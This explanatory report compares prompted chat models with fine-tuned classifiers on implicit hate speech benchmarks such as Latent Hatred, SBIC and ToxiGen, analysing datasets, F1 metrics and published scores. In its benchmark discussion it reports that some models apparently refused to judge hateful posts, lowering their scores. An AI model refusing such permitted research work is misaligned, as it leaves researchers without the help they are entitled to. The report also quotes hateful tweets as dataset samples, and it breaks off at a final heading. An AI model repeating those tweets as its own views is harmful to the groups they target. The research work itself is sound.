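# How well ChatGPT and similar models detect implicit hate without fine-tuning, and why they fall short

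## What implicit hate is and how its detection is tested

Implicit hate is speech that disparages a protected group through coded or indirect language, such as irony, metaphor or insinuation, without slurs or open threats. A protected group is one defined by race, religion, national origin, sex, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic. Explicit hate is openly hostile, as in "I hate immigrants", which a filter with a short list of phrases could catch. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem of implicit hate with the sentence "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." None of its words are rude, but most listeners will take it to imply that women are less qualified.

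Coded language helps writers get past keyword filters and deny the hostile meaning. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) describes this deniability as part of coded language's appeal to extremist groups. Since 2023, researchers have tested ChatGPT and other general-purpose language models on implicitly hateful posts, giving them only written instructions. Most have reported lower scores than small classifiers reach after training on the same dataset, though how well these scores measure the models' ability depends heavily on the test.

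### Six kinds of implicit hate

The standard taxonomy comes from ElSherief and colleagues, who based it on social science research and earlier work on abusive language. The percentages below are shares of the 6,346 implicit tweets in their final dataset. Another 1.2% fall under "other".

| Category | What it covers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Frustration at a minority's supposed privilege; claims that majority groups are the real victims of racism | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 24.2% |
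| Incitement to violence | Displays of in-group unity and power; praise for known hate groups and ideologies | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | 20.0% |
| Inferiority language | Claims that one group is worth less than another, including comparisons with animals or disease | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 13.6% |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 12.6% |
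| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links between a group and crime, terrorism or other bad traits; Holocaust denial and similar falsehoods | A mock plea for black people in Chicago to stop killing one another | 17.9% |
| Threats and intimidation | Indirect threats, including threats to rights, freedoms or opportunities | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 10.5% |

The categories can overlap, and some are broader than their names suggest. "Incitement" can include tweets that neither call for violence nor mention the people under attack. In their instructions to annotators, ElSherief and colleagues gave "He Told The World: The Immortal Words of Adolf Hitler" as an example of implicit hate. The tweet doesn't explicitly disparage anyone, so a reader has to treat praise of Hitler as an attack on the groups he persecuted.

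ElSherief and colleagues read the Disney tweet in the context of the hate group behind it, as a jab at the company for supposedly hiring only non-citizens and, by implication, only non-whites. Without knowing the source, a reader could mistake it for an ordinary complaint about outsourcing.

### The making of Latent Hatred

Much of the evidence on this question comes from a benchmark called Latent Hatred, or the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), which draws on tweets by US hate groups and their followers. ElSherief and colleagues started with the eight largest ideological clusters in a 2019 report by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation that tracks hate groups. The clusters include white nationalists, neo-Nazis, the Ku Klux Klan, black separatists and anti-Muslim groups. For each cluster, the team picked the three accounts with the most followers and collected every tweet,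 retweet and reply on their timelines from January 2015 to December 2017, for a total of 4,748,226 tweets.

They then kept only tweets with a word typical of one of the ideologies, such as "sharia" or "sanctuary". To remove open abuse, they deleted tweets that HateSonar, an existing classifier, labelled offensive, and then any remaining tweet with a term from two online lists of swear words and hate terms.

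Because of this selection, the harmless tweets come from the same timelines as the hateful ones and share their charged vocabulary, so a model should not do well just by detecting mentions of Muslims or immigration. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, quote a tweet from the non-hateful class that contains the words "white supremacy = pure evil".

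Labelling began with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers judged each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, after reading a definition based on Twitter's hateful conduct policy. The instructions also quoted the political strategist Lee Atwater on how racist appeals in American politics had moved from slurs to abstractions such as "states' rights". The majority vote decided each tweet's label, which resulted in 933 explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 non-hateful tweets.

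The six categories proved too subtle for crowdworkers, so three trained research assistants applied them to the 4,909 implicit tweets. They rejected some as not hateful, which left 4,153. Three categories were then very small, including irony with 134 tweets and threats with 57. To find more examples, the team trained a classifier on the expert labels, ran it over 364,300 unlabelled tweets and sampled from its predictions. They also took posts from two other datasets, one of them SBIC, described below. The assistants labelled the additions, which raised the total to 6,346. These additions changed the shares shown in the table, and irony and threats were much rarer in the original sample.

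Two annotators then wrote down the target group and the implied statement for each of the 6,346 tweets. The implied statement is the hostile claim that a tweet conveys without saying it. For "black people only seem to thrive in white countries. how strange", it is "black people can't survive without white people". Researchers can use these statements to check whether a model has found the right hostile meaning, which a yes-or-no answer cannot show.

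Published counts for the dataset vary. ElSherief and colleagues give the crowd-labelled total as 19,112, although their three classes add up to 19,133, and elsewhere in the same paper they list 22,584. The public dataset card, *Implicit Hate Speech* (2021), has 22,056. Later studies have worked with other versions:

- *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2022) has 12,143 tweets, of which 5,791 are implicit and 567 explicit.
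- *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (2024) has 20,391, with 7,100 in the hateful class.
- *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has 21,480, about 33% implicit and 5% explicit.
- Cheremetiev and colleagues have 18,666, because they drop the explicit tweets and keep 5,460 implicit and 13,206 non-hateful ones.

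Some of the variation has an obvious cause, such as removing explicit hate or including the added tweets, but some has no stated cause. From here on, this report uses a count of 19,133 for Latent Hatred, the sum of the three crowd-labelled classes, unless a study used another version. The differences matter because the proportion of hateful posts affects the scores.

### Three other datasets

The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), by Sap and colleagues, contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites such as Stormfront, with annotations for target groups and implied statements. Annotators judged whether a post could offend anyone, which is a broader category than hate, and later researchers convert these ratings into a hate label.

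To build the ToxiGen dataset, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups by showing it toxic or benign sentences to imitate. Most labels are based only on whether the prompt sentences were toxic or benign, but human annotators rated a test set of 792 statements.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes DynaHate, a dataset of 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Trained annotators wrote the entries over four rounds, trying to fool a classifier that the team kept retraining. Of the dataset's five types of hate, only "animosity" is implicit by definition, and it makes up 3,439 of the 15,065 hateful entries that have a type.

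Studies of implicit hate routinely use all of these datasets, sometimes with little regard for their differences. For instance, *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) merges every abusive category in SBIC and DynaHate, including explicit ones, into a single hate label. Much of a model's good score on such a test may therefore come from detecting explicit insults.

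### Prompting and training

A language model such as ChatGPT is first trained to predict the next word of a text. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which is further training on written instructions paired with suitable responses, so that the model answers a question where it might otherwise have continued with more questions. Training on human feedback typically comes next. People compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences, then adjust the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Developers have used this method to keep models from producing harmful content, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't Go To Extremes*. It may well also affect how a model judges other people's content.

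Researchers use a prompted model as a classifier by giving it instructions, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The plainest prompt in the study by Zhang and colleagues opens with "Given the statement, is this statement hate speech?" It then restricts the reply to "Yes or No", gives the post, and ends with the word "Answer" for the model to continue from. The researchers count "Yes" as hateful and "No" as not hateful. They also tried prompts that had the model choose between A and B, fill in a blank with "hateful" or "neutral", give an explanation, or name the target.

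Zero-shot prompting gives the model no labelled examples, while few-shot prompting includes a handful in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used six, balanced between the classes. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, used one hateful and one harmless post. The examples can indicate how a dataset separates hateful posts from harmless ones, but they are only part of the prompt and don't change the model.

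The plain prompt doesn't define hate speech, so the model relies on the sense of the term it learned in training. Researchers can add a definition to the prompt. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) includes one under which hate speech can be implicit and can work through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. A longer version adds an exception for attacks on someone's "personality traits, ideas, or opinions". A model could reasonably classify the same post differently under the two versions.

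In chain-of-thought prompting, researchers have the model write out intermediate steps before its verdict. For the sentence about hiring women, the steps might run as follows:

1. The speaker links hiring more women with lower standards.
2. That link makes sense only if women would fail the current standards.
3. So the sentence implies that women are less able.

Each reasoning step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. Zhang and colleagues label one of their prompts chain-of-thought, but under it the model answers yes or no before explaining. The explanation can't change the verdict, so results from that prompt are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

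Fine-tuning does change the weights. Researchers usually take a small encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns a post into a list of numbers, and add a layer that turns those numbers into a probability of hate. They then train it on labelled posts to reduce a penalty known as cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ]

Here N is the number of posts, y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one, and ŷ is the model's probability that the post is hateful. The loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. ElSherief and colleagues trained their classifier on 60% of their data, chose its settings on another 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%.

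A classifier trained for the task has learned from thousands of labels by the same annotators whose labels it must predict in the test, while a zero-shot model gets none in its prompt. If the classifier scores higher, the score alone doesn't show whether the prompted model missed the hostile meaning or detected it but applied a different standard for what counts as hate.

### Precision, recall and the two F1 scores

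A model tested on five hateful posts and five harmless ones might flag four of the hateful posts and three of the harmless ones.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 4/7 or 0.571. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, 4/5 or 0.8. Low precision means false alarms and low recall means missed hate. Hate F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

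Hate F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.571 × 0.8 / (0.571 + 0.8) = 0.667

Macro F1 also takes the harmless class into account. The model left three posts unflagged, two of them harmless, so precision for the harmless class is 2/3. It recognised two of the five harmless posts, so recall is 2/5. The F1 for that class is therefore 0.5, and averaging it with the other class's F1 of 0.667 gives a macro F1 of 0.583.

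Suppose another model labels every example hateful. Half of those labels are correct, so its precision is 0.5, and it misses no hateful examples, so its recall is 1. Its hate F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, again 0.667.

| Measure | Model that flags seven posts | Model that flags all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.571 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hate F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| F1 for the harmless class | 0.5 | 0 |
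| Macro F1 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Correct answers | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Two models can have the same F1 score on the hate class even if one of them labels every post hateful. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the hate and harmless classes, so it is lower for that model, which scores zero on the harmless class.

Zhang and colleagues gave the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7b their A-or-B prompt on a balanced sample of SBIC. It had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a hate F1 of 0.6667, exactly the scores it would get by answering "hateful" every time. The F1 looks like a modest success without the other two figures.

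The baseline depends on the share of hateful posts in the test set. If that share is p, answering "hateful" every time gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so the hate F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested prompted models on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, where the baseline is 0.667. In the 18,666-tweet version of Latent Hatred, 29% of tweets are hateful and the baseline is 0.453. In the 12,143-tweet version, with explicit hate included, it is 0.687. A hate F1 of 0.65 would therefore be well above the baseline on the larger version and below it on the smaller one.

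## Benchmark scores of prompted models and trained classifiers

The earliest scores on Latent Hatred date from 2021, before ChatGPT. ElSherief and colleagues trained several classifiers to tell implicit hate from harmless tweets, with explicit hate excluded. They also tested two existing tools that had not been trained on the dataset, HateSonar and Perspective API (a Google service that scores text for toxicity). The scores, out of 100, are averages over five runs.

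| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with augmented training data | 70.4 | 67.8 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| BERT | 68.9 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Linear classifier on word counts | 64.4 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 72.7 |
| Perspective API | 55.2 | 50.1 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| HateSonar | 43.8 | 39.9 | 48.6 | 54.6 |

For the augmented version, the team evened out the classes with paraphrases of training tweets, which they made by machine translation through Russian.

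The figures are consistent only if the F1 column gives F1 for the hateful class. Each value is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it, and the accuracies imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful. At that rate, a tool that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of about 53. Perspective API scored barely higher than that and HateSonar scored lower, but HateSonar was at a disadvantage because the team had deleted every tweet that HateSonar labelled offensive.

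The linear classifier learns a weight for each word and adds them up, so it can't infer what a sentence implies. It still came within 6 points of the best BERT model. Much of the difference between hateful and harmless tweets in this dataset must therefore be in vocabulary, which gives trained classifiers an advantage over zero-shot models.

### Prompted models on balanced samples

In June 2024, Kim and colleagues compared prompted models with a classifier they trained using LAHN, a method that concentrates on posts that are easy to confuse. For each training post, LAHN searches a store of recent posts with the opposite label for those with the most similar encodings. For a hateful tweet about immigrants, these are likely to include harmless tweets about immigrants. Training then moves the post's encoding away from theirs and towards that of a second version of the post, which can be the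 annotators' statement of what the post implies.

RoBERTa trained with LAHN reached an F1 of 80.6 on the Latent Hatred test set. With ordinary cross-entropy training, it reached 80.0 in one table and 79.1 in another table of the same paper, so differences of a point or less mean little here.

Kim and colleagues then prompted four chat models with 1,000 posts from each of two datasets. Half of the posts were hateful. All four models date from early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

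| Model | Latent Hatred, zero-shot | Latent Hatred, two examples | SBIC, zero-shot | SBIC, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 76.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 72.2 | 26.7 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 | 73.2 | 37.6 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 73.2 |

On Latent Hatred, the chat models all scored below the classifier's 80.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that small trained models are cheaper and more accurate. However, they tested the classifier on the regular test set, where hateful tweets are a minority, and the chat models on a balanced sample.

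They also don't state which type of F1 score they used for the chat models. The classifier's score of 80.6 is almost certainly macro F1. Its accuracy was 84.4%, and Cheremetiev and colleagues, who followed the same labelling, count 29% of tweets as hateful. Given those figures, an F1 of 80.6 on the hateful class would mean the classifier correctly identified more hateful tweets than the test set contains.

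The lowest scores in the table are also hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues don't explain how they scored refusals or answers in the wrong format. On a balanced sample, a model that always gives the same answer has a macro F1 of 33.3. If every answer is a valid yes or no, a model can score below that only by being wrong more often than right. If Claude 3 Haiku's 15.8 is a macro F1, either the model was less accurate than random guessing or it often refused and its refusals were counted as errors. If 15.8 is a hate F1, the model may have flagged about 9% of the hateful posts and either called all the other posts harmless or refused to judge them.

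Either way, two labelled posts raised the score to 72.2. Two posts can show a model what form the answer should take and that the user wants a verdict rather than a refusal, but they can't teach it much about antisemitic codes or anti-immigrant rhetoric. Cheremetiev and colleagues note that safeguards stop some models from discussing hateful content at all. The zero-shot scores of Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B therefore point more to problems with the prompt or the scoring than to an inability to recognise implicit hate.

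### How the metric and the sample change a score

Cheremetiev and colleagues published enough detail to show how far a score can move when the classifier stays the same. They trained BERTweet, an encoder built for tweets, on Latent Hatred. It found 81.8% of the hateful tweets in the test set and wrongly flagged 21.4% of the harmless ones. If p is the share of hateful posts, r the recall and f the share of harmless posts that the model flags, then

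Hate F1 = 2pr / (pr + p + (1 − p)f)

On a balanced sample, p is 0.5 and the result is

0.818 / (0.409 + 0.5 + 0.107) = 0.805

The table compares this with the scores that Cheremetiev and colleagues measured on the regular test set.

| BERTweet | 29% hateful (measured) | 50% hateful (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate F1 | 69.6 | 80.5 |
| Macro F1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |

The classifier makes the same errors at the same rates in all four cells, but its scores differ by up to 11 points. BERTweet could therefore rank near the top or near the bottom when compared with results from other papers, depending on which score is used.

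Some apparent progress on Latent Hatred comes from comparing different metrics. ElSherief and colleagues' 2021 BERT scored 68.9 in F1 on the hate class, while Kim and colleagues' plain BERT scored 77.5 in macro F1 in 2024. Converted to macro F1, the 2021 score is about 76.

Similar arithmetic narrows the gap between Kim and colleagues' classifier and their prompted models. If 29% of the test tweets were hateful, the classifier's accuracy and macro F1 imply that it found about 69% of the hateful tweets and flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. On a balanced sample, those rates would give it a hate F1 of about 77 and a macro F1 of about 80. Llama 3 70B scored 77.0 with two examples, which is level with the classifier if that figure is a hate F1 and about 3 points behind if it is a macro F1. If less than 29% of the test tweets were hateful, the classifier's converted scores would be a few points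 higher. Even so, the gap on Latent Hatred is modest, given that Llama was given two labelled posts and the classifier was trained on thousands.

Balanced samples can also inflate prompted models' scores. A model that finds 85% of hateful posts and flags 36% of harmless ones would have a hate F1 of 77 on a balanced sample but only 62 when 29% of posts are hateful, because it would have more harmless posts to flag by mistake. On a platform where hateful posts are even rarer, most of its flags would be false alarms.

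### Trained classifiers on other datasets

A classifier has an advantage on the dataset it was trained on, and testing it on a different dataset removes most of that advantage. Kim and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa this way, and Cheremetiev and colleagues tested newer and larger models. The table gives macro F1 for classifiers trained only on Latent Hatred.

| Classifier | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
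|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.5 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 60.8 |
| RoBERTa | 80.0 | 55.0 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa with LAHN | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned | 77.8 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Jasper, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

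BERT and RoBERTa score between 16 and 33 points lower on the other three datasets than on Latent Hatred. Random guessing would score about 50 on those three, so RoBERTa does slightly worse than chance on DynaHate. This is probably partly because DynaHate's annotators wrote entries to fool a RoBERTa classifier.

Zero-shot GPT-3.5 scored 74.0 on SBIC, 10 points more than the best RoBERTa trained on Latent Hatred. RoBERTa trained on SBIC scored 85.3 on SBIC but 59.7 on Latent Hatred, or 64.1 with LAHN, while zero-shot GPT-3.5 scored 72.0 on Latent Hatred. These small classifiers therefore beat GPT-3.5 only when they are trained on labels from the dataset used to test them.

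Llama 3 70B scores lower in this comparison, at 57.8 zero-shot on SBIC. If GPT-3.5's 74.0 is a hate F1, the model's macro F1 could be lower than RoBERTa's 64.0, but only if it found about 95% or more of the hateful posts and also flagged most of the harmless ones.

These transfer tests also don't show why GPT-3.5 did better. SBIC contains much explicit abuse, which a chat model may recognise easily. A classifier trained on Latent Hatred saw few slurs in training, because ElSherief and colleagues removed them from the dataset. SBIC's labels also measure offensiveness, which is a different standard from Latent Hatred's, so a classifier that correctly applies the standard it was trained on may still get a low transfer score.

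### Larger models as trained classifiers

In August 2025, Cheremetiev and colleagues published experiments that help separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of prompting. They averaged the numbers in the final layer of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B or Qwen3 8B, passed the result to a small classification module and fine-tuned the whole system on labelled tweets, rather than asking the model for a written verdict. A model used in this way can't refuse or fail to follow the answer format.

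These three models scored between 77.0 and 78.4 on Latent Hatred, about the same as plain BERT, which is many times smaller. Qwen3 8B beat BERT by about 11 points on ToxiGen but only 3 on DynaHate. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) also finds little benefit from size. On posts from Gab and Reddit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a macro F1 of 91.2 and RoBERTa has 90.2.

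Cheremetiev and colleagues had more success with embedding models, which developers train to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Jasper, with 2 billion parameters, had the highest score on Latent Hatred, and NV-Embed, with 7 billion, did best on the other three datasets. NV-Embed scored 77.0 on SBIC, slightly above the 76.1 that GPT-3.5 scored when given two examples. So although the older encoders fell behind a prompted GPT-3.5 outside their own dataset, not all trained classifiers now do.

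Size doesn't explain NV-Embed's lead, because it started out as Mistral 7B, a text-generating model slightly smaller than Llama 3 8B. Cheremetiev and colleagues suggest that generative models do worse because they are not designed for classification and because alignment training affects how they handle hateful content. The role of alignment training is a guess, since they didn't compare versions with and without it.

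Another experiment left the embedding models' weights unchanged and trained only the small classification module on top. With NV-Embed, this reached 79.8 on Latent Hatred, just 1.4 points less than full fine-tuning, and 72.7 on SBIC. NV-Embed's embedding of a tweet therefore already contained most of the information needed to predict the annotators' label, and training only located the boundary between the two classes.

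This finding weakens, but does not refute, the idea that language models lack the knowledge to recognise implicit hate. Some of the information the trained module extracts may be vocabulary, which the linear classifier of 2021 also used. But a module that relied only on the vocabulary of US hate groups would be unlikely to reach 72.7 on SBIC, because most SBIC posts come from other sources. A chat model that has to answer yes or no may also fail to use information that a trained module can extract from its internal representations.

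On Latent Hatred, models of very different sizes and designs all score between 77 and 82. The range may be this narrow because some labels are too inconsistent for any model to predict.

### Comparisons that favour prompted models

Bauer, Preisig and Volk (2024), in *Offensiveness, Hate, Emotion and GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 tweets from a benchmark of hate against women and immigrants. The benchmark isn't limited to implicit hate, but it is useful for testing how well classifiers handle tweets newer than much of their training data, because the test tweets date from July to September 2018 and much of the training data comes from an earlier collection.

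| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| BERTweet, fine-tuned | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5, 12 examples | 69.9 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 64.9 |
| GPT-4, 12 examples | 62.8 |

Three of the four prompted results are better than the fine-tuned classifier's. Bauer and colleagues attribute this more to the classifier's weakness than to any special ability of GPT. The best fine-tuned model in the original benchmark reached almost 80 on validation data that better matched the training data. The drop to the 50s resembles the drop Kim and colleagues measured between datasets, even though these tweets belong to the same benchmark.

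In the experiment, GPT-3.5 gained 27 points from 12 examples. Fewer refusals or malformed answers can't explain the gain, because Bauer and colleagues adjusted the models' word probabilities so that they could answer only with one of the labels. The examples raised the share of flagged tweets that were hateful according to the dataset from 45% to over 60%. Bauer and colleagues explain that the dataset counts only hate against women and immigrants, and that the examples let GPT-3.5 infer this restriction. Without them, it could be penalised for correctly recognising hate against other groups.

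GPT-4 did well without examples or any other information about the dataset's narrow definition, which Bauer and colleagues take as evidence that it had seen the test set during training. The same could be true of any public benchmark, including Latent Hatred, which has been online since 2021. If so, the prompted scores are too high, and the gap between prompted models and classifiers would be wider on new posts from the same source than the published scores suggest.

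Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection*, also report that a prompted model outperformed trained encoders. Their simplest prompt asks for a "Yes" or "No" answer to whether a comment is hate speech, and another adds a definition. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) calls their results promising but notes that encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa still dominate hate speech benchmarks.

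A model can get much of a good score on hate speech in general by detecting slurs and open threats, so that score doesn't directly measure how well it detects implicit hate.

### Tests with more than two labels

Some of the lowest scores for prompted models come from studies that required more than a yes-or-no answer. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 language models on a range of labelling tasks from the social sciences. The implicit hate task was to sort 498 tweets from Latent Hatred into the taxonomy's six categories. All the tweets were hateful, so the task measured whether a model could name the kind of hate, not whether it could detect hate. The prompted scores are averages over five wordings of the prompt.

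| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 62.5 |
| FLAN-T5 XL, the best zero-shot model | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 19.2 |
| Random guessing | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4 | 3.7 |

FLAN-T5, an open Google model instruction-tuned on many tasks, scored about twice as high as GPT-3.5 but only about half as high as RoBERTa. Giving the models five labelled examples helped little. FLAN-T5 XL rose to 34.6 and the larger XXL to 35.1, while the related FLAN-UL2 fell from 32.0 to 25.9.

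GPT-4's low score is more likely due to a fault in the answer format or the scoring than to a lack of understanding. With six classes of equal size, a model that always chose the same class would have a macro F1 of 4.8, and GPT-4 scored less than that. It also scored 26.9 on a yes-or-no test for misinformation, where guessing gives 50. Yet it scored 76.0 at identifying a tweet's stance on Donald Trump, the highest of all the models.

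The result for GPT-3.5 has a clearer explanation. Ziems and colleagues found that it fell back on "stereotypical" in 64% of its errors, where the correct label was often a more specialised term such as "white grievance". They also studied a sample of 50 errors from the models they tested:

- Of the tweets wrongly labelled as stereotypes, 86% named a social group. The definition requires a tweet to link the group to particular traits, but the models often applied the label wherever a group appeared.
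- Six errors involved humour, and only two required social or political knowledge.
- In five cases the model had picked another category that was also valid.

Missing knowledge thus explains few of these errors. Most seem to come from unfamiliar definitions, which people also struggle to apply without training. When ElSherief and colleagues first gave the six categories to crowdworkers, agreement was below 30%. RoBERTa had learned the categories from thousands of expert labels, while the prompted models had only a list of options.

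Ziems and colleagues also had models write explanations, including statements of what hateful posts in SBIC imply. Across all their writing tasks, people preferred the best models' output to the human reference about half of the time. A model can therefore be poor at choosing a researcher's label but good at stating a hidden meaning. Fine-tuned RoBERTa also beat the best zero-shot model on most of the classification tasks other than hate speech, though it led by less than a point on recognising emotions.

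In *What's in a phrase?*, a master's thesis at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Im (2025) prompted Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba, to label 4,126 tweets from Latent Hatred as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. Im tried several ways of improving the prompt.

| Method | Macro F1 | F1 for implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, plain instruction | 24.9 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2, with definitions | 25.7 | 23.0 |
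| Qwen2, one example per label | 32.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2, eight examples per label | 43.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2, eight examples and the names of the categories | 46.1 | 41.2 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 63.9 | 66.7 |

Examples in the prompt helped much more than definitions alone, which made little difference, and the best prompt combined examples with the taxonomy's categories. When Im had Qwen2 sort tweets directly into the individual categories, the macro F1 fell to 21.6, and the model identified fewer than 2% of the harmless tweets as harmless.

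Qwen2's F1 for implicit hate was only 17.0 because it usually recognised such tweets as hateful but labelled them explicit. According to Im's figures, it labelled only about 4% of the hateful tweets as "not hate" under the plain instruction. Im found that implicit tweets were especially likely to be labelled explicit when they contained aggressive or dehumanising language. This error matters when classifying types of hate, but not to a moderator who only wants to know whether a tweet is hateful.

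Merging explicit and implicit hate into a single class gives a fairer comparison with the yes-or-no studies. Qwen2's macro F1 with the best prompt then rises to about 67. A BERT model that Im trained on the individual categories and tested on the same tweets rises to about 80, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 13. Qwen2 found more of the hateful tweets than BERT did, about 79% against 69%. BERT still scores higher because it wrongly flagged only 11% of the harmless tweets, compared with 39% for Qwen2.

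## Missed hate, false alarms and unreliable confidence

A prompted model can score poorly by missing hateful posts or by flagging harmless ones. In Im's study, Qwen2 mostly flagged harmless posts. Zhang and colleagues found both errors when they compared GPT-3.5 with two open-weight chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7b.

They ran each model with all five prompt forms on balanced samples of 1,200 posts from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from SBIC and 260 from ToxiGen. Before sampling, they removed posts with profanity so that the models couldn't rely on it.

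### Two opposite failures

The table shows the results on Latent Hatred, scored out of 100. It omits Llama 2's result with the plain prompt because the published F1 doesn't match the precision and recall reported with it.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Hate F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Choose A or B | 70.1 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer, then explain | 73.5 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 26 |
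| GPT-3.5 | Fill in the blank | 73.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer, then name the target | 74.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain yes or no | 76.1 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | Choose A or B | 61.4 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 43 |
| Llama 2 7B | Answer, then explain | 64.7 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 33 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fill in the blank | 59.5 | 92.6 | 72.5 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | Answer, then name the target | 60.1 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 56 |
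| Mixtral | Choose A or B | 51.6 | 99.5 | 68.0 | 93 |
| Mixtral | Answer, then explain | 61.6 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 51 |
| Mixtral | Fill in the blank | 50.3 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 99 |
| Mixtral | Answer, then name the target | 60.6 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 53 |
| Mixtral | Plain yes or no | 57.7 | 83.4 | 68.2 | 61 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags. Zhang and colleagues don't list it, but it follows from their precision and recall figures because their sample was balanced. With the A-or-B prompt, GPT-3.5 caught about 455 of the 600 hateful tweets. Those made up 70.1% of the tweets it flagged, so it also flagged about 194 of the 600 harmless tweets, or 32%.

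Mixtral flagged nearly every tweet as hateful under two of the prompts. Its F1 with the A-or-B prompt was 68.0, barely above the 66.7 it would get by labelling every tweet hateful. GPT-3.5 was more balanced, but it missed between 24% and 37% of the hateful tweets. Much of this difference doesn't show up in F1. Llama 2 with the fill-in-the-blank prompt had almost the same F1 as GPT-3.5's best result, although it flagged 63% of the harmless tweets, compared with 26% to 32% for GPT-3.5.

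The choice of prompt changed how often GPT-3.5 answered "hateful" but had little effect on how well it told hateful from non-hateful text. Prompts that caught more hate also raised more false alarms, and recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by 43 to 46 points under all five prompts. The gap for Llama 2 was also fairly stable, at 26 to 30 points.

Mixtral's results depended much more on the answer format. On SBIC, it flagged about 70% of the harmless posts with the plain prompt but only 21% when it also had to name the target. With the A-or-B prompt, it flagged every SBIC post, but on ToxiGen it raised no false alarms and caught only 16% of the hateful posts. A consistently oversensitive model would be unlikely to reverse like this. The labelled examples in the prompt may have pushed it towards a different letter on each dataset, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

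GPT-3.5 did far better on ToxiGen than on Latent Hatred. On ToxiGen, it raised no false alarms under any prompt, and its F1 was between 96 and 98.

### Group names and sensitive topics

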